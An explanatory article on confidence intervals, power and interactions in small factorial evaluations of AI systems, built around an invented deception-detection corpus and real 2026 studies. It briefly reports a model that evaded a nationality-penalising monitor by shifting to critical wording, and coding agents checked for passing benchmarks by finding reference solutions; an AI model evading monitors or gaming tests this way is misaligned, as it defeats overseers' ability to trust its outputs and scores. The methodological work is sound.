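# Small factorial evaluations of AI systems: intervals for each cell, labels from one annotator, and claims about a field

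## What a small factorial evaluation is and what its numbers estimate

To evaluate an AI system, evaluators give it a set of test items and score its answers. In a factorial evaluation, they vary two or more conditions, such as the language and topic of a request, and test every combination. The design has long been used in experimental statistics, and several 2026 studies of language models use it to find the conditions under which a model's behaviour changes.

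Many of these evaluations are small, with ten to thirty items for each combination, and often one person alone decided the right answer to each item. Whether a table of such results supports the conclusions people draw from it depends on what each number estimates, which is less obvious than it looks.

### Why evaluators cross conditions

A factor is a condition that the evaluators vary, and its levels are the values it takes. If language is a factor, its levels may be Korean, English and Hindi. The effect of one factor may depend on another, and an evaluator who varies one factor at a time while holding the others fixed can miss this.

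Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, looked for this in requests for computer code. They varied the prompt's output format, persona and urgency, with three levels of each, and ran all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models. If the effects had simply added up, three separate experiments would have been enough. For GPT-4o-mini they did not. A prompt that asked for JSON (a structured data format), assigned an expert persona and conveyed moderate urgency had a pass rate 12.2 percentage points below the prediction from the three separate effects. That is the most extreme of forty such figures (eight combinations in five models), so chance has probably inflated it. Still, shortfalls of 3 to 12 points recurred in the GPT-4o family, while the newer GPT-4.1 family was resistant to the effect.

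Averages can also hide large effects in particular conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed six models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model that organises its steps). The choice of scaffold changed one DeepSeek model's safety score on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 points. The average effect of a scaffold was a poor guide to such changes.

Crossing factors also reduces the number of items an evaluation needs. The textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* points out that every comparison uses all the experimental subjects, grouped differently each time. With 120 items and three two-level factors, for example, an evaluator can compare 60 items with the other 60 for each factor.

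### Why the cells stay small

A cell is one combination of factor levels and the items in it. The number of cells is the product of the number of levels in each factor, so it grows fast. Three factors with two levels each make eight cells, and a fourth makes sixteen, which requires either twice as many items in total or half as many in each cell. Messing (2026) observes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that crossing every possible factor soon becomes too expensive, and recommends a small pilot study to find out which factors are worth the money.

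Evaluation is most expensive for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running that evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000, and running a leading model once through GAIA, one agent benchmark, can cost $2,829.

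Human labels are scarce too. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), two people annotated 300 responses to check an automatic judge. These covered ten languages and three models, which leaves ten responses per cell. The plan for *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a safety study of groups of AI agents, was 1,200 runs across five conditions in each of 16 languages, or 15 runs per cell.

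Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, asked which of fourteen models should answer which kind of question. The evaluation crossed seven task types with three languages, with 14 items in each cell. Lee decided not to base any claim on a single cell, and listed the places where the paper breaks this rule.

### An invented corpus of 120 items

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model can recognise deception by other AI systems. They show it two transcripts, each a record of an AI system at work, and ask which one is deceptive. The test and its counts are invented to make the arithmetic concrete. The corpus has 120 items, each a pair of transcripts in random order. The items vary in the length of the transcripts, their domain and the stakes of the situation. Each of these three factors has two levels, which gives eight cells of 15 items each. One model answers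 every item once.

| Length | Domain | Stakes | Items | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Finance | Low | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Short | Finance | High | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Short | Medicine | Low | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Short | Medicine | High | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Long | Finance | Low | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Long | Finance | High | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Long | Medicine | Low | 15 | 11 | 73% |
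| Long | Medicine | High | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| All | | | 120 | 84 | 70% |

An answer counts as correct when it matches the reference label, the answer the evaluators treat as right. The labels here are single-annotator labels, because one person decided which transcript in each item is deceptive and nobody independently checked those decisions. The chance level, the average score from guessing, is 50% because each item has two answers and the random order makes them equally likely. The weakest cell scored 8 of 15, half an item above the 7.5 expected from guessing.

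Evaluators also report results for groups larger than a cell. A stratum is any group of items that has its own result, and a cell is the smallest stratum in a factorial design. For example, the 60 long items form one stratum, with 46 correct answers, and the 60 short items form another, with 38.

The main effect of a factor is the average difference it makes across the levels of the other factors. The model is right on 46 of the 60 high-stakes items and 38 of the 60 low-stakes items, so the main effect of stakes is 13.3 percentage points. Length has the same effect, and domain has a smaller one of 6.7 points in favour of medicine. An interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes with the level of another. Among short transcripts, the model is right on 17 of 30 low-stakes items and 21 of 30 high-stakes items; among long ones, it is right on 21 and 25 of 30. The gain is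 the same, so the interaction between stakes and length is zero in these counts, though an interaction of exactly zero is rare in real data. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes tests of the main effects of modality and search on the accuracy of language models, and of the interaction between them.

Each of these figures is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives a range around it. The interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, and evaluators usually aim for 95%. An interval used to decide whether a result differs from a reference value, such as chance, is called a decision interval. If a cell's interval includes 50%, the data have not ruled out that the model was guessing in that cell.

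*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a real safety evaluation with a similar design. It contains 300 pairs of situations in which an agent might take a certain action, such as uploading a file. The two versions in a pair differ in one fact, which makes the action safe in one and unsafe in the other. The evaluation presents each version in a 2×2 design that varies the framing of the agent's next move and the options available. The framing is either a checkpoint, where the agent only decides on the proposed action, or a natural continuation of the task. The agent can either act or stop, or it has a third option of doing something different. *SameFact* tested six models this way, and the effect of the options differed in direction between models. The pairs also divide into 12 cells of 25 by kind of safety fact and setting. Every pair appears in all four combinations of framing and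 options, so comparisons between combinations use the same material. In the invented corpus, each item belongs to only one cell, such as short finance items, so any comparison between cells also compares different items.

### Four sources of doubt

A score of 70% describes exactly how often one model, on one occasion, agreed with one person on 120 particular items. People run evaluations to draw broader conclusions, which are uncertain because a different draw of items or another run could give a different score, the labels may be wrong, and the items and models may not represent anything wider.

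A different set of 120 equally suitable items would have given a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and illustrates it with a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. This result doesn't show that B is better, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. The number of questions a model gets right varies across such draws of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two is not unusual.

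How much this matters depends on which quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address the problem in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is expected performance on the wider population of questions that the benchmark is meant to represent. The interval for generalised accuracy is wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, and NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Researchers who ask whether a model can recognise deception want generalised accuracy, even if they don't specify it.

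Variation between runs is easier to observe, because the evaluator can run the test again. Language models choose their words partly at random, and their answers can change even when the settings reduce that randomness as far as possible. Lee put all 294 questions to all fourteen models twice, with identical settings, and 221 of the 4,116 scores (5.37%) changed, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score, but they are less likely to do so within a cell, which has far fewer answers. At that rate, about six of the 120 answers in the invented corpus would change on a second run, and a single change moves a cell's score by almost seven points.

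Wang's name for this is prediction noise, and it adds to data noise in a precise way. Let $A$ be the score on an item (1 if right, 0 if wrong), $x$ the item and $\varepsilon$ the randomness of the run. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term on the right is the data variance and the second is the prediction variance. A model that always gets the same half of the items right and a model that tosses a coin on every item both score about 50% and have a total variance of 0.25, so one answer per item is not enough to tell them apart. The consistent model's variance is all data variance, and repeated runs on the same items would return the same score. All of the coin-tosser's variance is prediction variance, and its average over many runs would settle close to 50% on any set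 of items.

NIST gives a milder example from real data. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent when the same question was repeated, but varied more between questions.

An interval computed in the ordinary way from 84 correct answers out of 120 accounts for both the draw of items and the variation between runs, but not for wrong labels. Messing distinguishes more generally between reliability and validity. The scatter that comes from items, prompts, judges and repeated runs is a matter of reliability, which evaluators can estimate by varying these things and measuring how the scores change. Whether a judge is correct and whether the items cover what they are supposed to cover are matters of validity, which require outside evidence.

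Such evidence is hard to get for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling a transcript as strategically deceptive makes a claim about what the system believes and wants, and that for current models such a claim may not be determinately true or false. One of their cases is a model that learned to summarise loan applications under a biased reward. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model began describing applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language. It may have planned to hide the bias, or it may have learned a reflex, and we can't tell which from the text of the summaries. If an item in the invented corpus paired such a summary with an ordinary one, the annotator would still have to choose between them, and the evaluated model's score would reflect whether it made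 the same choice. Labels that follow from how an item was constructed can also be disputed. Two annotators audited 120 of the SameFact pairs, and for 13 pairs at least one annotator did not confirm that the unsafe version involved the intended violation.

Even with perfect labels and endless reruns, the items and models might not represent those the researchers want to draw conclusions about. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) divides factors into fixed and random ones, and a claim to generalise concerns other levels of the random factors. In a test of whether models can find a checkmate in one move, the number of worked examples in the prompt is a fixed factor, while the board position is a random one, drawn from a pool. In the invented corpus, the items are the random factor, and length, domain and stakes are fixed. The results can therefore support a claim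 about further items in finance and medicine, provided that somebody drew the 120 items from a population of such items. If the annotator made them up one by one, it is unclear what population they represent. The results give no direct evidence about other domains, such as law or warfare.

The model is also a fixed factor. Messing treats models this way because evaluators usually choose them deliberately and do not intend to generalise to a population of models. Many safety papers do intend to generalise, at least in their abstracts. "Language models can recognise deception" is a field-level claim, meaning that it covers a whole class of models and not only the systems and items tested. The invented corpus includes only one model from that class.

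## The interval for one cell and why it often includes chance

In two cells of the invented corpus, the model got 11 of 15 items right, or 73%. Whether we can rule out guessing depends on the formula used for the interval. The most common formula gives 51% to 96%, which excludes the chance level of 50%, but a better one gives 48% to 89%, which includes it.

The formulas below treat the items in a cell as independent draws from a wider population of such items. Items that share a scenario break this assumption, and a later section covers them. Let $n$ be the number of items in the cell, $k$ the number of correct answers, $\hat p = k/n$ the score and $p$ the true accuracy. If the items are independent, $k$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

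### Four formulas

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. It takes the score and adds and subtracts a multiple of its standard error:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 11 of 15 the standard error is 11.4 percentage points, so the interval extends 22.4 points on either side of 73.3%.

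The formula is weak because it calculates the standard error as if the observed score were the true accuracy. As the score approaches 100%, the standard error shrinks towards zero. For a score of 12 out of 15, the upper limit is 100.2%, which is impossible. For 15 out of 15, the interval has no width, which implies that the model's true accuracy is exactly 100%, but a model with a true accuracy of 95% gets all 15 items right 46% of the time.

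The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by working backwards. For each possible true accuracy $p$, it uses the standard error that $p$ itself would imply, and keeps $p$ if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, and its two roots are the limits:

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

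This interval is centred on the score the model would have had with $z^2 \approx 3.84$ extra items, half of them answered correctly, rather than on its actual score. For 11 of 15, this moves the centre from 73.3% to 68.6%, and the interval extends 20.5 points on either side.

The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) does without the normal approximation. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the accuracy at which a model would get $k$ or more items right only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit $p_U$ is the accuracy at which it would get $k$ or fewer right only 2.5% of the time:

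$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025.$$

The upper limit is 100% when every answer is right, and the lower limit is 0% when every answer is wrong. This construction guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true accuracy is, but it makes the interval wider.

Bayesian statistics offers a fourth option, the credible interval. If the evaluator first treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, then after $k$ correct answers out of $n$ the true accuracy has a Beta$(1+k,\,1+n-k)$ distribution, and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Given the starting assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this particular interval, whereas the 95% of a confidence interval describes how often the method's intervals would contain the true accuracy over repeated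 samples.

| Method | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 51.0% to 95.7% | 59.8% to 100.2% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 48.0% to 89.1% | 54.8% to 93.0% | 79.6% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 44.9% to 92.2% | 51.9% to 95.7% | 78.2% to 100% |
| Beta$(1+k,\,1+n-k)$ | 47.6% to 89.0% | 54.4% to 92.7% | 79.4% to 99.8% |

Only the Wald interval excludes chance at 11 of 15. An evaluator who used it on the invented corpus would report that the model beat guessing in four of the eight cells, compared with two under any of the other methods.

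### How often the intervals contain the true value

Simulation can settle whether the Wald interval is simply the more sensitive method, because the true accuracy is known. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

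Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often on smaller tests. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage at every test size, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was conservative, containing the true value more often than its nominal rate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta.

The comparison favored the Beta interval because the simulation drew its true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. With accuracies drawn from narrower distributions, the Beta intervals were too wide on small tests, though the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of questions grew.

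An average over all accuracies is also a poor guide to what happens at chance, the accuracy that matters most for a decision interval. The binomial distribution gives the exact probabilities there. With 15 items, the Wald interval excludes 50% whenever the model gets at least 11 or at most 4 right. A model that guesses does this 11.8% of the time, more than twice the 5% that the evaluator intended. The Wilson interval excludes 50% only when the model gets at least 12 or at most 3 right, which happens to a guessing model 3.5% of the time. The Wald interval's extra findings therefore come from a looser standard.

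In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a larger comparison to choose the default methods for evalstats, a software package for analysing small evaluations. For right-or-wrong scores, the simulations used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated samples for each combination of pass rate and sample size. The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

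| Items | Wald | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

The figures for Wald at 15 items look very poor partly because seven of the twelve pass rates lie within ten points of 0% or 100%, where the interval performs worst. Wald did better on samples drawn from real benchmark results, with 84.9% coverage at 15 items against 96.1% for Wilson. Clopper-Pearson averaged 97.6% in the simulations and never fell below 95%, but its intervals were about a tenth wider than Wilson's. The Jeffreys interval, which is closely related to the Beta interval, uses Beta$(\tfrac12+k,\,\tfrac12+n-k)$ and scored slightly better than Wilson on a measure that combines coverage and width. Arawjo chose Wilson anyway, to keep the package's methods frequentist.

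The bootstrap can also be misleading on small samples, though many researchers use it when they distrust the normal approximation. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed items, with replacement, and takes the interval from the spread of their scores. Resampling can't produce an outcome that the original sample lacks. If the model got all 15 items right, every resample also contains 15 right answers, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as Wald's does. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. That advice is on the cautious side for single scores on real benchmark data, where the ordinary bootstrap reached about 95% coverage by 80 items, but the Wilson interval is no harder to compute, so there is little reason to risk using the bootstrap.

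The evalstats package also does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. The cells of the invented corpus have exactly 15, and Lee's cells, described in the previous section, have 14. The cutoff has no special standing in theory, and a Clopper-Pearson interval for nine items is still valid, though very wide. Arawjo describes the cutoff as loosely informed by the simulations, in which 15 was the size where false positives were hardest to control without losing the ability to detect real effects. Arawjo also considered evidence that methods for correcting automatic judges work poorly with very few human labels.

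Collapsed intervals also appear in published evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues computed Wald intervals for models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition, and found that some had zero width and others extended past the possible range. Larger samples don't remove the problem when the count is zero. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked whether coding agents had passed tasks by exploiting the benchmark, for example by finding the reference solution in the project's history. On one benchmark, they confirmed no such violations by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 96 tasks. A Wald interval would put the true rate at zero, while the Wilson method, which they used, gives an upper limit of 3.8%.

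### Why a cell so often touches chance

Even with a sound formula, six of the eight cells in the invented corpus have intervals that include 50%, although the model was right on 70% of the items overall. This is expected when each cell has only 15 items.

A guessing model averages 7.5 right answers out of 15, but the number varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 1.9. To say that a score differs from chance, an evaluator needs a score that guessing would seldom produce. The usual two-sided 5% test allows guessing to cross the upper line 2.5% of the time and the lower line 2.5% of the time. Guessing yields 11 or more right answers 5.9% of the time, which is too often, and 12 or more 1.8% of the time. So the cell needs 12 correct answers, or 80%. (A one-sided test, which puts the whole 5% on the upper side, needs 12 as well.)

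If the model's true accuracy is 70% in every cell, it gets 10.5 items right per cell on average. It reaches the 12 needed to exclude chance only 29.7% of the time. This probability of detecting a real difference is the power of the test, and evaluators usually aim for at least 80%. With eight such cells, an average of 2.4 would reach 12. All eight would reach it in about six of every 100,000 evaluations, and none would in about 6% of evaluations.

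In the invented corpus, two of the eight cells passed, those with long, high-stakes items in finance and in medicine. An accuracy of 70% in every cell would produce close to that number of passes, so the results don't show that the model recognises deception only in long, high-stakes transcripts. To claim that the cells differ, the researchers would have to compare them with each other, a separate calculation that the next section covers.

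Pooling the eight cells gives 84 correct answers out of 120, with a Wilson interval of 61.3% to 77.5%, well above chance. This interval is about 16 points wide, compared with 41 points for a cell with 11 of 15 correct. However, the pooled figure estimates average accuracy over an equal mix of the eight conditions, not accuracy in any one of them. A model could reach the same average by performing very well in some conditions and guessing in others.

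If the researchers want a verdict on each cell, they need more items. The normal approximation gives the number required for 80% power when the true accuracy is 70%:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{0.7-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 47.$$

The exact binomial calculation is slightly less favourable. With 47 items, the test requires 31 correct answers and has a power of 78%. With 48 items, it requires 32 and the power falls to 75%. With 49 items, it still requires 32 and the power rises to 81%. The power fluctuates because the requirement changes in whole items, and it stays above 80% only from 54 items on.

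Eight cells of 47 items each would require 376 items, more than three times the size of the corpus. Even with 80% power in each cell, the chance that all eight pass is only 17%. An accuracy of 70% is also fairly far from chance. If the true accuracy were 60%, the same formula would give 194 items per cell.

### Cells that pass exaggerate

Low power also inflates the results that look most convincing. A cell of 15 needs a score of at least 80% to pass, so if the true accuracy is 70%, every cell that passes overstates it by at least ten points. The passing scores average 84%, which makes the model's 20-point advantage over chance look like 34 points.

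| True accuracy | Probability that a cell passes | Average score of cells that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 82% |
| 60% | 9% | 82% |
| 70% | 30% | 84% |
| 80% | 65% | 86% |
| 90% | 94% | 91% |

The right-hand column hardly changes as true accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, so once an evaluator has selected a cell because it passed, its score is very weak evidence of the model's accuracy there. The two passing cells of the corpus scored 80% and 87%, an average of 83%, and an evaluator who quoted only those would be reporting little more than the passing threshold. The exaggeration fades only when true accuracy is so high that nearly every sample passes. A cell of 15 has 80% power when true accuracy is between 84% and 85%.

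The same selection affects the intervals. A 95% interval contains the true value in 95% of all samples, but not in 95% of the samples that an evaluator picks afterwards for their high scores. Reporting every cell, whether or not it passed, removes this bias. A later section describes methods that estimate the cells together and pull extreme scores towards the rest.

### An interval that includes chance is not evidence of guessing

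The intervals for the six remaining cells include chance, but this doesn't show that the model was guessing there. An interval of 48% to 89% includes 70% and 85% as well as 50%, and the score is closer to the first two.

To show how much evidence a cell provides, the table gives the probability of its score at 70% accuracy divided by the probability at 50%. A ratio above 1 favours 70%.

| Correct of 15 | Cells in the corpus | Wilson interval | Ratio, 70% against 50% |
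|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 30% to 75% | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 36% to 80% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 42% to 85% | 2.2 |
| 11 | 2 | 48% to 89% | 5.2 |
| 12 | 1 | 55% to 93% | 12 |
| 13 | 1 | 62% to 96% | 29 |

In four of the six cells whose intervals include chance, the score is more probable if the true accuracy is 70% than if the system is guessing, and in two of those it is five times as probable. A score of 9 correct is about equally probable either way. Only the lowest score, 8 correct, is more probable under guessing, and it is weak evidence. Starting from the uniform assumption, the Bayesian calculation likewise gives a 96% probability that the true accuracy exceeds 50% after 11 of 15 correct, and a 60% probability after 8 of 15.

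The six cells that did not beat chance individually do beat it when pooled. Together they contain 59 correct answers out of 90, for which the Wilson interval is 55% to 75%. This holds even though they were the lowest-scoring cells, a selection that biases their pooled score downwards.

To show that a model performs at chance, an evaluator has to set a margin, such as within ten points of 50%, and show that the whole interval lies inside it. This is impossible with 15 items, because even a score of 7 or 8, the closest to 50%, gives an interval that includes accuracies from about 30% to about 70%. Fitting the interval between 40% and 60% takes more than 90 items, even if the score is exactly 50%.

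A single changed answer could also move some cells from "indistinguishable from chance" to "better than chance" or the reverse, which a table of verdicts doesn't show. The cells with 11 correct are one correct answer short of "better than chance", and some answers in Lee's test changed on a second run.

### Reference values in two real tables

So far the reference value has been the chance level of 50%. Real tables often require a different value, and sometimes 50% is the right reference for reasons unrelated to guessing.

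*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined whether language models' revised answers were wrong more often than right, both when the models debated other models and when they reviewed their own work. The natural threshold was therefore 50%. In all 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method analysed, more than half of the revisions gave a wrong answer, and in 13 of them the Wilson interval lay entirely above 50%.

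The exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash debating graduate-level science questions. It made 116 revisions, of which 53% were wrong, and the interval of 44% to 62% includes 50%. When the same model reviewed its own answers to the same kind of question, it made only 27 revisions, but 78% of them were wrong and the interval of 59% to 89% excludes 50%. Whether an interval includes 50% depends on how far the score is from 50% as well as on the number of observations. Nilayam and colleagues caution that their revisions come from the same questions over several runs, agents and rounds, so these intervals may understate the uncertainty.

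The other table comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can correct a model's mistakes by altering its internal states. The model's triage task was to read a patient's message and flag any hazard that called for action. A physician wrote 132 hazard cases in 18 categories, and the paper reports how many the unaltered model, Steerling-8B, detected in each category. Each category is a stratum with its own small sample, so the same formulas apply even though the categories aren't combinations of crossed factors. Eight categories have between 9 and 16 cases. The table adds Wilson intervals to the paper's counts.

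| Hazard category | Detected | Share | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatric emergency | 7 of 9 | 78% | 45% to 94% |
| Misuse escalation | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| Obstetric emergency | 8 of 13 | 62% | 36% to 82% |
| Drug interaction | 3 of 9 | 33% | 12% to 65% |
| Privacy by proxy | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Privacy | 3 of 11 | 27% | 10% to 57% |
| Prescription adherence | 2 of 16 | 13% | 3% to 36% |
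| Medication reconciliation | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |

The sensible reference for chance is the false-alarm rate, because a model that flagged messages at random would flag hazardous and harmless ones at the same rate. Steerling-8B flagged 16 of the 68 harmless cases that the physician wrote, or 24%. A reference of 50% would be wrong because the model wasn't choosing between two equally likely answers and could flag any number of messages. Compared with 50%, the intervals would make six categories look like guesswork and two (prescription adherence and medication reconciliation) look worse than guessing.

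The intervals for the top three categories are entirely above 24%, the rate for random flagging, so the model did better than random flagging in these. The intervals for the other five include 24%, even for medication reconciliation, where the model detected none of the ten cases. Random flagging at 24% would miss all ten about 7% of the time. The 24% rate is itself an estimate, with a Wilson interval of 15% to 35%, so the result for obstetric emergencies, with a lower limit of 36%, is less secure than it first appears.

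The comparison with random flagging may not matter to a hospital, though. An upper limit of 28% means that the model probably misses most hazards in medication reconciliation, which is a useful finding about safety even if the interval leaves open whether the model does better than random flagging.

The remaining ten categories contain between two and seven cases. In three of them, including suicide risk and cardiac emergency, the model detected both cases, a detection rate of 100%. The Wilson interval for 2 of 2 is 34% to 100%, but its lower limit is too high. Random flagging at 24% would catch both cases 5.5% of the time, more than the 2.5% that a two-sided test allows in each tail, so the interval should include 24%. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval, 16% to 100%, does. It is safer with so few cases because the normal approximation behind the Wilson interval is poor.

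None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the scoring. Basu and colleagues decided whether the model had flagged a hazard by searching its reply for phrases such as "call your doctor". When they tried a refined search, the number of hazards that Steerling-8B detected across the whole study rose from 51 to 62 of 144. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model they tested, the share detected rose from 45% (interval 37% to 53%) to 73%.

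## Main effects, interactions and many tests at once

In the invented corpus, only the two cells with long, high-stakes transcripts beat chance. This doesn't show that the model does better there than in the other six cells, because the tests compared each cell with 50%, not with the other cells. Only one answer separates long, high-stakes finance, which passed with 12 correct out of 15, from long, low-stakes medicine, which failed with 11.

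This mistake is common, and Gelman and Stern (2006) address it in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. They point out that results with very different p-values may differ by no more than chance, a problem beyond the familiar one that any threshold is arbitrary. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.) *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which they would call strong evidence. The two results lie 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.53. If they come from two experiments of the same size, the difference between them has a standard error √2 times that of either result, so the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. Two experiments on the same effect would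 differ by at least that much 28% of the time.

### Testing whether the cells differ

A homogeneity test asks whether the eight scores vary more than they would if the model had the same accuracy in every cell. That accuracy would be about 70%, or 10.5 correct answers per cell. The test squares each cell's distance from 10.5, adds up the squares and divides by the variance of a single cell's count:

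$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{(k_i-10.5)^2}{15\times0.7\times0.3}=\frac{18}{3.15}\approx5.7.$$

If accuracy is the same in every cell, this statistic averages about 7, its degrees of freedom (one less than the number of cells), and exceeds 5.7 about 57% of the time. The eight scores therefore vary slightly less than we would expect if the cells had equal accuracy.

The five-answer gap between the best cell (13 correct) and the worst (8) is about what chance would produce on average if all eight cells had the same true accuracy of 70%. A normal approximation that treats these two as the only cells gives p = 0.046, while Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few items, gives 0.11. Neither p-value accounts for the selection of this pair, which the researchers would have picked out of 28 because it had the largest gap.

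The test doesn't show that the cells are equal, either. If the true accuracies differed as much as the observed scores do, the test would give a significant result only about 35% of the time with a corpus of this size.

### The main effects use every item

The factorial layout allows more sensitive comparisons than comparing one cell with another. A contrast is a weighted sum of cell scores whose weights add up to zero. For the main effect of length, each of the four long cells has a weight of +1/4 and each short cell has a weight of −1/4. This compares 60 items with 60 instead of 15 with 15.

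The model got 46 of the 60 long items right and 38 of the 60 short ones, a difference of 13.3 points. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.767\times0.233}{60}+\frac{0.633\times0.367}{60}}\approx8.3\text{ points},$$

and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 30 points. Comparing just one long cell with one short one would give an interval of about 33 points on either side. Even with all 120 items, though, the researchers can't say whether length helps at all, and a difference of about 27 points would be as compatible with the data as none.

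### Why interactions are harder to estimate

The interaction between length and domain is the effect of length in medicine minus its effect in finance. The corpus has 30 items in each combination of the two factors. The model got 20 short and 24 long medicine items right, and 18 short and 22 long finance items right. In both domains it got four more long items right than short ones, so the estimated interaction is zero.

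To see how precise this estimate is, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single answer and $N$ the total number of items. Each of the four groups has $N/4$ items, so its mean has a variance of $4\sigma^2/N$. Write $D_M$ and $D_F$ for the effects of length in medicine and finance. Each is a difference between two group means and has a variance of $8\sigma^2/N$. The main effect averages them and the interaction subtracts them:

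$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\frac{D_M+D_F}{2}\right]=\frac{4\sigma^2}{N},\qquad \mathrm{Var}\left[D_M-D_F\right]=\frac{16\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The variance of the interaction is four times that of a main effect, so its standard error is twice as large. In the corpus the standard error is 16.5 points, and the 95% interval for the interaction extends about 32 points on either side of zero. Even if length added 28 points in medicine and took away 2 in finance, an interaction of 30 points, the researchers could easily have obtained these counts. They can report that they found no interaction, but not that the effects are additive. For the interaction of all three factors, the interval doubles again, to about 64 points on either side.

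Interactions are also often smaller than main effects. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers a study with 80% power to detect a main effect, where the interaction is half that size. A study has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, so it is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, and the study has about 11% power to detect it. In a thousand such studies, about 110 interaction estimates would be significant. Those would exaggerate the interaction's size about 3.5 times on average, and about four of them would have the wrong sign. Reaching 80% power for the interaction requires a standard error one quarter as large, which takes 16 times as many items.

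If length really makes a difference of 13.3 points in the invented corpus, an evaluator needs about 370 items to have 80% power to detect it. Detecting an interaction half that size with the same power would require about 5,900 items.

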